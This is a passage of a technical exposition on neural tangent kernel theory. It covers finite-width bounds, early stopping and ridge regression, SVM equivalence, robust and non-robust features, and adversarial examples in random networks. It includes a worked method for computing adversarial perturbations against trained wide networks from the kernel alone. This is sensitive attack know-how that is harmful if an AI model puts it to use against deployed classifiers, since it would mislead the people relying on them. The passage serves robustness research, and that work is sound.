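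Opposite labels take much longer to fit when the inputs are closer together. At a separation of 0.01 radians, the errors take about 430 units of time to halve, and the coefficients tend to about $\pm619$.

### How close a real network comes

The formula is exact for a trained network only in the limit of infinite width. Lee and colleagues bound the gap between a finite-width network and its linearisation, for fully connected networks whose hidden layers all have width $m$. Their theorem assumes squared loss, a limiting Gram matrix with no zero eigenvalue and a step size below a threshold. For any input of length at most 1, the largest gap during training is then at most of order $m^{-1/2}$, with probability as close to 1 as desired. A hundredfold increase in width should therefore cut the bound by a factor of ten. The theorem gives only the rate, so it doesn't determine how large the gap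 is at width 1,000.

Arora and colleagues compare the trained network directly with regression on the infinite-width kernel. They consider ReLU networks with $H$ hidden layers of equal width and multiply the output by a small constant $\kappa$. After unlimited training, the network's prediction at a given unit test input is within $\varepsilon$ of the kernel regression prediction $K(x,X)K^{-1}y$ with probability $1-\delta$. The required width is polynomial in $1/\kappa$, $H$, $n$, $\log(1/\delta)$ and $1/\lambda_0$, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. The theorem also requires $1/\kappa$ to be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(n/\delta)$. It does not specify the degrees of these polynomials, so it proves that some finite width suffices but cannot be used to calculate one.

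For robustness, it also matters which inputs a theorem covers. The guarantee by Arora and colleagues holds for a test input chosen in advance. It extends to a finite list of inputs, even an exponentially long one, but an attacker chooses from a continuum after seeing the trained network. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that holds simultaneously at all inputs in a bounded region and at all training times. For smooth activations, the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$, where $c$ depends on the architecture. Under the paper's conditions, a wide enough network and its linearisation therefore give nearly the same output even at an input that an attacker has chosen.

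Experiments at ordinary widths agree well with the theory. Lee and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps and found that the kernel's change during training fell roughly as $1/m$, faster than the theorem's bound. The difference between a network's initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel fell only as $1/\sqrt m$, so the initial kernel predicted the network's training better than the infinite-width kernel did. A residual network with 1,024 channels, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, also behaved much like its linearisation. These runs used deliberately small step sizes. The gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width.

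### The random initial output

A network with random weights does not start at zero. In the two-layer network of the example, the initial output at a unit input has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ when the width is infinite, which is not much smaller than the labels. Training removes this random output at the training inputs, but elsewhere it leaves

$$f_0(x)-K(x,X)K^{-1}f_0(X).$$

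Halfway between the two training inputs, the remainder has a standard deviation of only 0.13. At an input perpendicular to both, the kernel values are zero, so kernel regression predicts 0 and training leaves the network's initial output unchanged. The random initialization alone therefore determines the network's predicted class.

Averaging over many initialisations removes the remainder. Lee and colleagues show that the outputs of an infinitely wide trained network are Gaussian across initialisations, with the kernel regression prediction as their mean. The mean and variance of the outputs of 100 trained networks of width 8,192 closely followed the predicted curves throughout training. A single network is one draw from this distribution, so its output differs from the kernel prediction by the random remainder.

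Mirrored initialisation removes the remainder from a single network. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, write the network as

$$f(x)=\frac{g(x;w_1)-g(x;w_2)}{\sqrt2}$$

and give $w_1$ and $w_2$ the same random initial values. The two halves cancel, and the initial output is zero at every input. Each half contributes half of $g$'s kernel, so $f$ has the same kernel as $g$. The constant $\kappa$ that Arora and colleagues use serves the same purpose approximately. It multiplies the initial output by $\kappa$ and the kernel by $\kappa^2$. The second factor cancels in $K(x,X)K^{-1}$, so the endpoint stays the same, but training takes $1/\kappa^2$ times as long.

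### Step size, repeated inputs and the loss

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, but gradient descent with small enough finite steps reaches the same interpolant. A step of size $h$ multiplies the error along each eigenvector of the linearised model, with eigenvalue $s$, by $1-hs$, so $(1-hs)^k$ replaces $e^{-st}$ after $k$ steps. The errors still vanish if $h$ is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. Lee and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, 2 divided by the sum of the smallest and largest eigenvalues. In the two-point example this threshold is 2, and a step of that size multiplies one error component by $-1/3$ and the other by $1/3$. Gradient descent then reaches the same function as gradient flow by a very different path.

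The formula also needs an invertible Gram matrix. If the same input appears twice with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the direction that separates the two labels has eigenvalue zero. Training cannot fit the difference between the labels, so the output at that input converges to their average, 0. Distinct but nearly identical inputs leave the matrix invertible, so the network eventually fits their labels. But the theorem describes the network at convergence, and a real training run may stop long before that.

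The equation is linear because the loss is squared error. Most classifiers instead minimise cross-entropy, which compares predicted class probabilities with the labels. These probabilities depend nonlinearly on the outputs, so even a constant kernel gives no closed form like the one above. A worse problem arises when each label assigns probability 1 to a single class. The loss then keeps falling as the outputs grow, so the outputs have no finite limit and the weights eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the gap between the network and its linearisation could grow much larger late in training with cross-entropy.

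Plenk and colleagues prove that label smoothing keeps the network in the kernel regime. It gives every class a positive target probability, so the outputs that minimise the loss are finite. Liu and colleagues find that the kernel of the class probabilities keeps changing at any width. The two results are compatible because Plenk and colleagues treat the softmax as part of the loss and linearise the scores that enter it.

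### Early stopping as an approximate ridge

Stopping training early leaves the small-eigenvalue components of the labels mostly unfitted, and a ridge has a similar effect. For a component with eigenvalue $s$, the fitted fraction is $1-e^{-st}$ when training stops at time $t$ and $s/(s+\lambda)$ with a ridge $\lambda$. In the two-point example with labels $+1$ and $-1$, a ridge of $1/3$ and stopping at $t=3\ln2$ both fit half of each label. When both labels are $+1$, the same ridge fits two thirds of each label and stopping at the same time fits three quarters, so no single ridge reproduces early stopping for both sets of labels.

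A natural way to pair the two methods is to set $\lambda=1/t$. Early stopping then fits every component more closely than ridge regression does. The difference in the fraction fitted peaks at about 20 percentage points, for eigenvalues near $2.5\lambda$. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that with this pairing the statistical risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every stopping time. The result needs no assumptions on the features, but it bounds an average squared error, so it doesn't imply that the two methods are equally vulnerable to an attacker who looks for the worst input.

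### Penalising distance from the initial weights

A true ridge comes from penalising how far the weights move. Hu and colleagues add such a penalty to the squared loss:

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i;w)-y_i\big)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2 .$$

With zero initial output, the linearised network is $f(x)=\langle\phi(x),w-w_0\rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the gradient of the output at the initial weights $w_0$. The displacement $w-w_0$ is therefore the coefficient vector of a linear model, and the penalty is its squared norm. Minimising this objective is by definition kernel ridge regression with ridge $\lambda$, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to its solution. (Hu and colleagues write the ridge as $\lambda^2$.)

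Hu and colleagues found a second method that gives the same solution. They give each training example its own trainable number $b_i$, which starts at zero, and train $f(x_i)+\sqrt\lambda\,b_i$ to fit the label. Since $b_i$ affects only one example, it adds $\lambda$ only to that example's diagonal entry in the Gram matrix. These numbers can absorb part of a wrong label, and the user discards them after training. For the linearised model, Hu and colleagues prove that the network weights follow the same path under both methods.

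Their experiments with deliberately corrupted labels partly confirm the theory. The two methods gave essentially the same test error for a wide two-layer network trained to distinguish 5s from 8s on MNIST. They differed somewhat for an 11-layer convolutional network, perhaps because of its finite width or the noise of training on small batches. The second method also helped an ordinary ResNet-34 trained with squared loss on CIFAR-10. With 60 per cent of the labels corrupted, it reached 83.9 per cent test accuracy, against 78.7 per cent for early stopping. But Hu and colleagues thought this network was probably outside the kernel regime, in which case their theorem does not explain the gain.

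The theorem concerns the linearised model, but Plenk and colleagues prove that the penalty keeps a real network close to its linearisation, with the same error rate of $(\log m)^c/\sqrt m$. Their result covers squared loss. It also covers cross-entropy with ordinary labels, because the penalty stops the outputs from growing without limit.

### Why weight decay is different

Ordinary weight decay penalises $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, which pulls the weights towards zero rather than their initial values. In a wide network, fitting the data barely moves each weight, so the decay dominates and the weights shrink roughly as $e^{-\lambda t}$. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) works out the consequences for networks that are homogeneous of degree $k$, meaning that multiplying all trained weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^k$. For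 a ReLU network without biases, $k$ is the number of trained weight layers.

The gradient of such a network scales as $c^{k-1}$, and the kernel, a product of two gradients, scales as $c^{2(k-1)}$. With the weights shrinking as $e^{-\lambda t}$, the kernel becomes $K_t=e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}K_0$. At $\lambda=0.01$ it halves about every 35 units of time with two weight layers, and about every 12 with four. The outputs obey

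$$\dot f=-K_t\,(f-y)-k\lambda f .$$

For $k\ge2$, the term that fits the labels vanishes, but the term that shrinks the output does not. An infinitely wide network under squared loss therefore first learns the labels, and then its output on every training input decays to zero. The derivation relies on a conjecture about how products of a network's derivatives scale with width. This conjecture has been proved for polynomial activations but has only experimental support for the usual ones.

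Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari observed the first part of this in a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000 trained on 200 MNIST images. The training loss followed the fixed-kernel prediction until the fit was nearly complete, then rose. Late in training, the finite network's output did not fall all the way to zero. Stopping at the lowest training loss still gives a regularised model, but ridge regression with a fixed kernel describes it only approximately.

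Weight decay gives true ridge regression when $k=1$. The two-layer network with fixed output signs has $k=1$, and shrinking its hidden weights does not change which neurons are active. Its kernel therefore stays constant, and the outputs settle at $K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. In the two-point example, weight decay with $\lambda=1/3$ halves the fitted outputs. At finite width, the equivalence holds only for a limited time, because the initial weights shrink exponentially while the learned changes stay at order $m^{-1/2}$. After a time of about $(\ln m)/(2\lambda)$, the two are comparable in size and neurons start to switch between active and inactive.

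Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the kernel starts to decay in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*. They trained both layers of ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs, starting from large weights. During the initial fit, the kernel changed by a vanishing fraction of its size, and the errors settled near those of kernel ridge regression, $-\lambda(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. Weight decay then shrank the neurons, and their weights gradually lined up along a few shared directions, a form of feature learning that cannot happen with a fixed kernel.

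In one run with 200 neurons and four training points, the training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons' directions were still widely scattered. By epoch 80,000 the neurons had formed tight groups, and the learned function closely approximated the target. In this small example, the network generalised better after it had left the kernel regime.

### Soft-margin loss and support vector machines

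Least squares penalises an output of 2 for a label of $+1$ as heavily as an output of 0. The hinge loss, $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, is zero once the margin $yf(x)$ reaches 1. A soft-margin support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear model in a feature space that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2+C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i f(x_i)\big).$$

A larger $C$ puts more weight on fitting the data, so $1/C$ acts like the ridge. The solution has the form $f(x)=\sum_i y_i\alpha_iK(x,x_i)$ with every $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and examples with margins above 1 have $\alpha_i=0$. In the two-point example, both coefficients equal the smaller of 3 and $C$, so the SVM gives the same function as ridgeless regression when $C\ge3$. At $C=3$, which corresponds to a ridge of $1/3$, the SVM fits both labels exactly, while ridge regression predicts half of each label.

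Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine*, extended the kernel correspondence to this loss. They penalise only the weights of the last layer. Because the output is linear in those weights, the penalty adds a simple decay term, and with a constant kernel the output follows the equation of an SVM under subgradient descent:

$$\dot f(x)=-f(x)+C\sum_{i:\,y_i f(x_i)<1}y_i\,K(x,x_i).$$

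They obtain similar results for other losses, including regularised logistic regression. At finite width, they bound the gap between the network and the kernel method by order $(\ln m)/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, where $\lambda=1/C$. This bound assumes that the weights stay within a fixed distance of their initial values and that the loss has no corners, which excludes the hinge loss.

The assumption about the weights is hard to reconcile with the penalty. A penalty strong enough to produce the term $-f(x)$ also shrinks the initial weights of the last layer by a factor of $e^{-t}$. The earlier layers' contributions to the kernel contain the squares of those weights, so these contributions shrink by a factor of $e^{-2t}$, much as under ordinary weight decay. The equation therefore describes early training well, but the claim that the network and the SVM converge to the same solution is less certain.

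Penalising distance from the initial weights avoids this problem. With that penalty and zero initial output, the linearised network is a soft-margin SVM by definition. The theorem of Plenk and colleagues implies that the real network stays close to this SVM if the corner of the hinge loss is smoothed.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on 128 MNIST images of 0s and 1s. The outputs of a three-layer ReLU network of width 10,000 stayed close to those of the SVM, and wider networks agreed more closely. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) later built certificates on this equivalence. The certificates are proved for the SVM, so they apply to a trained network only as far as the equivalence holds.

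## Computing adversarial examples from the kernel

The kernel gives a formula for a trained wide network's output, and differentiating it with respect to the input gives the most damaging small change to that input. This makes it possible to compute an attack on a network before training it. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) derived this attack in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* and tested it on finite-width networks. They also used the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix to split the prediction into features, and found that some withstand attacks much better than others.

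### An attack that needs no trained weights

If the initial output is zero, the prediction after training time $t$ is a weighted sum of kernel values. Its gradient is the same weighted sum of kernel gradients:

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j(t)\,K(x,x_j),\qquad \nabla_x f_t(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j(t)\,\nabla_x K(x,x_j),$$

with $\alpha(t)=K^{-1}(I-e^{-Kt})\,y$. The weights $\alpha_j$ do not depend on $x$, so an attacker computes them once and reuses them for every test input.

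To apply FGSM, Tsilivis and Kempe turn the output into a class probability with a sigmoid function and use the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is $\nabla_x f_t(x)$ times a number that is negative for label $+1$ and positive for label $-1$. Since FGSM keeps only signs, the size of that number is irrelevant, and the attack becomes

$$x'=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x f_t(x)\big).$$

Squared loss is suitable for training but not for the attack. It penalises outputs that overshoot the label as well as those that fall short, so when an output overshoots, an attack that increases the loss would push the input deeper into the correct class.

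With more than two classes, each class $r$ has its own output $f_r$, and the attack follows the sign of $\sum_r p_r\nabla_x f_r-\nabla_x f_c$, where $p_r$ is the predicted probability of class $r$ and $c$ is the correct class. PGD can use the same gradient formula. Tsilivis and Kempe also derived variants from a Taylor expansion of the output, and these behaved much the same in practice.

The attacker has to know the architecture, which determines $K$, and the training inputs, labels and training time, which determine $\alpha(t)$. The kernel attack needs neither the trained weights, which ordinary white-box attacks use, nor the many queries or substitute model that black-box attacks use. However, it requires the whole labelled training set, which an attacker who only queries the model does not need. The formula also contains the test input's true label, but the sign of $f_t(x)$ can replace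 it when the model classifies the input correctly.

### A worked attack on two training points

In the two-point example, the fully trained predictor is $f(x)=3\,(K(x,x_1)-K(x,x_2))$, with the positive input $x_1$ and the negative input $x_2$ 60 degrees apart. For unit inputs separated by an angle $\theta$, the kernel $\cos\theta\,(\pi-\theta)/2\pi$ falls with $\theta$ at the rate

$$\frac{\sin\theta\,(\pi-\theta)+\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

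A test input between the two, 20 degrees from $x_1$ and 40 degrees from $x_2$, has kernel values of 0.418 and 0.298 respectively. The output is therefore about 0.359, and the predicted class is $+1$. Turning the input towards $x_2$ lowers the first value and raises the second, which gives the output a slope of about $-2.02$ per radian.

If the output fell linearly, it would reach zero after $0.359/2.02\approx0.178$ radians, or 10.2 degrees. By symmetry, the real boundary lies midway between the training inputs, so the prediction flips after 10 degrees. The linear estimate is almost exact here because the kernel is only slightly curved between the two points.

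The same attack under an $\ell_\infty$ budget depends on the choice of coordinates, so we place $x_1$ at $(1,0)$ and $x_2$ at $(0.5,\,0.866)$. The gradient at the test input is then about $(1.03,\,-1.78)$, so the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the first coordinate and adds $\varepsilon$ to the second. Dividing the output by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components gives a linear estimate of 0.128 for the budget that flips the prediction; the true value is 0.127.

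Stopping the training early does not move the boundary, because it multiplies both the output and the slope by $1-e^{-t/3}$. At $t=3\ln2$ the output is 0.18 and the slope is $-1.01$. At $t=0.03$ both are about a hundredth of their final values, but the same rotation of 10 degrees still flips the prediction. The size of the gradient is therefore a measure of robustness only when compared with the margin.

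Early stopping has a simple effect here because the labels lie along a single eigenvector. On real data they do not, so stopping early can move the boundary and change the direction of the attack.

### From the kernel to trained networks

The calculation is exact only for an infinitely wide network, so Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether finite networks also misclassify the adversarial examples it produces. They used the example's two-layer ReLU architecture at widths 1,000 and 10,000. The tasks were to classify all ten MNIST digits and to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images of each. For each dataset, they trained three networks on squared loss for 100,000 epochs, using full-batch gradient descent with a step size of 0.01. The $\ell_\infty$ budgets were 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10.

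The hidden weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1. This keeps the initial output small without changing the initial kernel. It also makes the test harder for the theory than the widths suggest, because weights a hundred times smaller need to change only a hundredth as much to switch a neuron on or off. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted the remaining initial output before comparing the network with the kernel.

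Tsilivis and Kempe first measured the cosine similarity between the network's loss gradient and the kernel's gradient at the matching training time. The two stayed closely aligned throughout training. For cars and planes, the plot covers similarities from about 0.86 to 0.96, and the MNIST plot in the supplement covers a wider range, from about 0.70 to 1. They matched epochs to kernel time by hand at epoch 1,000 and assumed the two were proportional from there, because the theory alone did not supply the correspondence.

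A similarity of 0.9 is enough for a strong attack. If the pixel gradients of the kernel and the network follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, perturbing the input along the signs of the kernel's gradient lowers the network's margin, to first order, by 90 per cent as much as using the signs of the network's own gradient.

The experiments fit this estimate. Attacks computed from the kernel reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as FGSM with full access to the weights, and both eventually drove robust accuracy to 0 per cent. On MNIST, where the budget was much larger, the plotted robust accuracy never exceeded about 2 per cent.

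The end of training is the least informative part of this comparison, because both attacks have reduced accuracy to zero by then and cannot be ranked. The better evidence comes from earlier in training on cars and planes, when the networks still resisted some attacks and the two accuracy curves fell together. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey, describes the kernel attack as almost equal to PGD and as transferring strongly between models. This goes further than the transfer experiment allows, because Tsilivis and Kempe compared the kernel attack with FGSM there, and only on networks whose architecture matched the kernel's.

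The kernel explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks of the same architecture. Networks with different random seeds had very similar gradients, which clustered around the kernel's gradient. An attack on one such network also works on another because both approximate the same function. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that this might extend to networks of different depths, since each layer's kernel is a simple function of the previous one, but they did not test it.

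### One feature for each eigenvector

The kernel formula also shows which parts of the prediction an attack exploits. Let $s_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, with the largest eigenvalue first. At the end of training, the prediction is a sum of $n$ functions, $f(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)$, where

$$f_i(x)=\frac{v_i^\top y}{s_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i .$$

Tsilivis and Kempe call each $f_i$ a feature of the model. The gradient of the prediction is the sum of the features' gradients, so they can attribute a part of every attack to each feature and display that part as an image.

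On the training inputs, $f_i$ takes the values $(v_i^\top y)\,v_i$. Its correlation with the training labels is proportional to $(v_i^\top y)^2$, so it is never negative, but $f_i$ may still fail to predict the labels of new data. In the two-point example, the eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ is orthogonal to the labels, so its feature is zero and the other feature makes up the whole prediction.

To measure a feature's usefulness, Tsilivis and Kempe recorded its accuracy when it alone classified held-out images. A feature is useful if it beats guessing, which means accuracy above 50 per cent for cars and planes and above 10 per cent for the ten digits. To test robustness, they attacked each image with FGSM aimed at that one feature and measured the accuracy again. They counted a feature as robust if this accuracy was clearly above zero. That standard is lenient, and a stronger attack than FGSM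 could lower the scores.

They applied these measures to the kernels of fully connected and convolutional networks of several depths. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust in every kernel, and they looked much alike across architectures. Some had a visible meaning. For cars and planes, the fourth feature seemed to represent an image's dominant colour, and the fifth seemed to respond to horizontal edges.

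The RKHS norm suggests why features with larger eigenvalues tend to be more robust. The norm of $f_i$ is $|v_i^\top y|/\sqrt{s_i}$, and its root-mean-square value on the training inputs is $|v_i^\top y|/\sqrt n$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the background section, changing the feature by its typical size requires moving the input by at least $\sqrt{s_i/n}$ in feature space. In the two-point example that distance is 0.41, so flipping the prediction at $x_1$ requires a rotation of at least about 20 degrees, and the actual flip takes 30. For the same kernel, if an eigenvalue is only a ten-thousandth of $n$, the bound guarantees robustness only to rotations of up to 0.02 degrees. A feature with such a small eigenvalue could still be robust to larger rotations, so the relationship between eigenvalues and robustness in real data is an empirical finding.

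Many useful features turned out to be fragile. Some are among the first 100 in the spectrum, and others are much further down. The four that Tsilivis and Kempe show rank between 1,018 and 8,085 out of 10,000. Their class accuracies range from 67.9 to 72.3 per cent, but they look like random noise to a human.

In the kernel regime, training fits the features with large eigenvalues first. If these are also the robust features, the network learns robust features early and then gains further accuracy from fragile ones. Tsilivis and Kempe use this to explain why robust accuracy falls during ordinary training while clean accuracy rises. The order of learning follows from the kernel formula, but the evidence linking eigenvalues to robustness comes from their measurements.

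### Keeping only the robust features

An obvious defence is to discard the fragile features. Tsilivis and Kempe ranked the features by measured robustness and built predictors from only the most robust ones, adding one feature at a time. They attacked each predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations computed from the predictor itself, and with perturbations computed from the full kernel.

Selecting a subset of features helped somewhat for cars and planes, and robustness peaked at an intermediate number. For the ten digits of MNIST, no selection reached worthwhile accuracy without losing robustness.

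This can happen because a sum of robust features need not be robust. Suppose one feature has the value 1 at some input and another has the value $-0.9$. An attacker has to change either feature by at least 0.9 to reverse its sign, but their sum is only 0.1, so a small change to each is enough to reverse the sign of the sum.

Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of standard models are unlikely to be enough and that some form of data augmentation, such as adversarial training, seems necessary. Their evidence supports this for the method they tried, which kept each selected feature at its original weight. A different weighting of the same features might do better. The experiment also leaves open whether a kernel with different features would succeed.

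### Robust and non-robust features in ordinary networks

The distinction between robust and non-robust features comes from work on ordinary deep networks by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, they argued that adversarial examples exist because images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if the correlation stays positive under the worst perturbation within the budget. Tsilivis and Kempe use accuracy instead of correlation.

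Their best evidence comes from training on images that look mislabelled. They changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a target class, then labelled it as that class. A slightly altered photo of a dog might be labelled "cat". When the target classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on these images still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of the unaltered test images. A network trained on ordinary data classified 95.3 per cent correctly, and random guessing would get 10 per cent.

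With random targets, a little information from robust features might leak into the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which the original class determined the target, so that every robust feature indicated the wrong class. Accuracy on real images was still 43.7 per cent, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that are useful on those images.

They also analysed a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. The most accurate linear classifier multiplies the class mean by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it gives a large weight to directions with little variation. Suppose one coordinate has class means $\pm1$ and standard deviation 1, and an independent second coordinate has means $\pm0.1$ and standard deviation 0.1. Each predicts the class equally well, but the classifier gives the second ten times the weight. A classifier that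 uses both coordinates is 92 per cent accurate, and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 0.18 is enough to flip an average input. Using only the first coordinate reduces accuracy to 84 per cent but raises the required perturbation to 1. The inverse Gram matrix in kernel regression similarly magnifies the components of the labels along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether robust features are enough to make a classifier robust, but both results can hold if adversarial training creates robust features that the initial kernel lacks. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that retained mainly the features of an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those of the original. Ordinary training on these images produced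 a classifier with good accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. Its robust features came from a network that had learned them through adversarial training, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe could only choose among features that the architecture and the data had fixed before training began.

Non-robust features do not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples with perturbations from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. The kernel formula cannot represent these blind spots because it gives every network with the same architecture and training data the same prediction, apart from the random initial output.

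Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, and are not artefacts of the dataset. The visualisations by Tsilivis and Kempe look more like noise, but a feature whose gradient looks like noise to a person may still respond to meaningful patterns in the images. Fragile features also occur outside photographs of everyday objects, as the title of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports.

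Networks may learn features in a different order outside the kernel regime. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a two-layer convolutional network that learns features, using synthetic data with sparse robust features and dense fragile ones. They proved that standard training mainly learns the fragile features, whereas in the kernel experiments the robust ones came first. The data assumptions and the training regime both differ, so the contrast does not show which is responsible.

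A leading feature can be robust to small changes in pixel values and still fail on images from a different source. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied shortcuts, which are patterns that dominate the training data but fail elsewhere. They found that in linear networks trained on clusters of unequal size, shortcuts corresponded to the larger eigenvalues. Experiments with a two-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18 gave similar results.

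### Cost and larger models

The kernel attack avoids training a network, but it still requires a lot of computation and memory. Attacking one image in the car-and-plane task requires the derivatives of 10,000 kernel values with respect to 3,072 pixel values, about 31 million numbers. For 50,000 training images, the Gram matrix alone has 2.5 billion entries and takes 20 gigabytes in double precision. Tsilivis and Kempe limited their visualisations to fairly simple models because kernel derivatives are so demanding to compute. They also said that their claim that kernel attacks match white-box attacks needed a thorough study across architectures, kernels and datasets.

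For larger models, researchers can use the empirical kernel of the trained network, but they then need its weights. Storing the parameter gradients also soon becomes impossible. Lin (2025) estimates in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* that storing these gradients for 1,000 inputs, 100 million parameters and 100 output classes would take 40,000 gigabytes. Lin avoided this with the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the leading eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the kernel matrix, without storing the matrix.

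With this method, Lin computed leading eigenvectors for Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, on 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. The eigenvectors matched grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or a past-tense verb. They matched 13 of 14 properties better than the principal components of the model's activations did. The theory does not predict this success because the model is not in the kernel regime, but the result supports the idea that kernel eigenvectors can identify meaningful features in a modern architecture. Lin did not attack the model, measure how robust these features are, or test whether intervening on them changes the model's behaviour.

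## Why networks that stay near their initial weights are easy to attack

The kernel attack exploits what a network has learned from its training data, but networks in the kernel regime can also have a weakness that is present before training. With high-dimensional inputs, the random initial function is very sensitive to small input changes, and training that barely moves the weights may leave this sensitivity in place. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this idea for all networks that stay close enough to their initial weights, however they were trained. How much the theorem implies for the kernel regime depends on its conditions on width, dimension and distance from the initial weights.

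### Attacks on untrained networks

If the $d$ weights of a linear function $f(x)=v^\top x$ are independent standard Gaussians, its output at an input of length 1 is also a standard Gaussian, so its typical size is 1. The gradient with respect to the input is $v$, whose length is about $\sqrt d$. Moving the input along $v$ or $-v$, whichever shrinks the output, therefore brings the output to zero after a distance of $|f(x)|/\|v\|$, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. A slightly longer step flips the output's sign.

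The two-layer ReLU network with random signs $a_r$ and Gaussian hidden weights $v_r$ behaves in much the same way. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r:\,v_r^\top x\ge0}a_r v_r .$$

About half of the neurons are active, and each weight vector has a squared length of about $d$. The random signs make the cross terms nearly cancel, so the gradient has length about $\sqrt{d/2}$. The output has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/2}$, so the ratio of output to gradient length is again about $1/\sqrt d$. For MNIST, with $d=784$, the output is typically about 0.7 and the gradient length about 20, so a step of 0.036, or 3.6 per cent of the input's length, is typically enough to reach the decision boundary.

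This estimate assumes that the gradient stays nearly constant along the step. A step of 0.036 in a direction chosen in advance switches only about 1.1 per cent of the neurons on or off, which changes the gradient by about 15 per cent of its length. But an attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, and most of the work in the proofs is showing that the gradient still stays nearly constant when the direction depends on the weights.

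Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*. They showed that gradient descent with many steps finds adversarial examples on random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A two-layer network of this shape has far fewer neurons than input coordinates, the opposite of the kernel regime.

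Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to wide networks and showed that one gradient step is enough. For ReLU networks, their result covers widths from about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$. They also note that the attacker can replace the gradient with the direction $\sum_r a_rv_r$, which does not depend on the input, so the same perturbation, up to sign, works on most inputs.

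Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, showed that random ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. The perturbation is still of order $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input, where $d$ is the input dimension, with a constant that grows with depth. They also found that the result can fail if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, because the network can then be almost constant, with no sign changes for an attacker to find.

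*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) proved that exponentially wide networks are no safer, which the earlier proofs had left open. Montanari and Wu track the output only along the gradient direction, whereas the earlier proofs control it in a whole neighbourhood of the input. Their theorem has no upper limit on width and also covers the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide untrained network. The attack's success probability tends to 1 only as $d$ grows, and the theorem does not cover trained networks.

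### A theorem about every network near its start

Wang and colleagues asked whether training can remove the weakness if the weights stay close to where they began. They use the two-layer ReLU network above, with fixed output signs and inputs of length 1. Fix an input $x$ and a constant $C$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the initialisation, a single step

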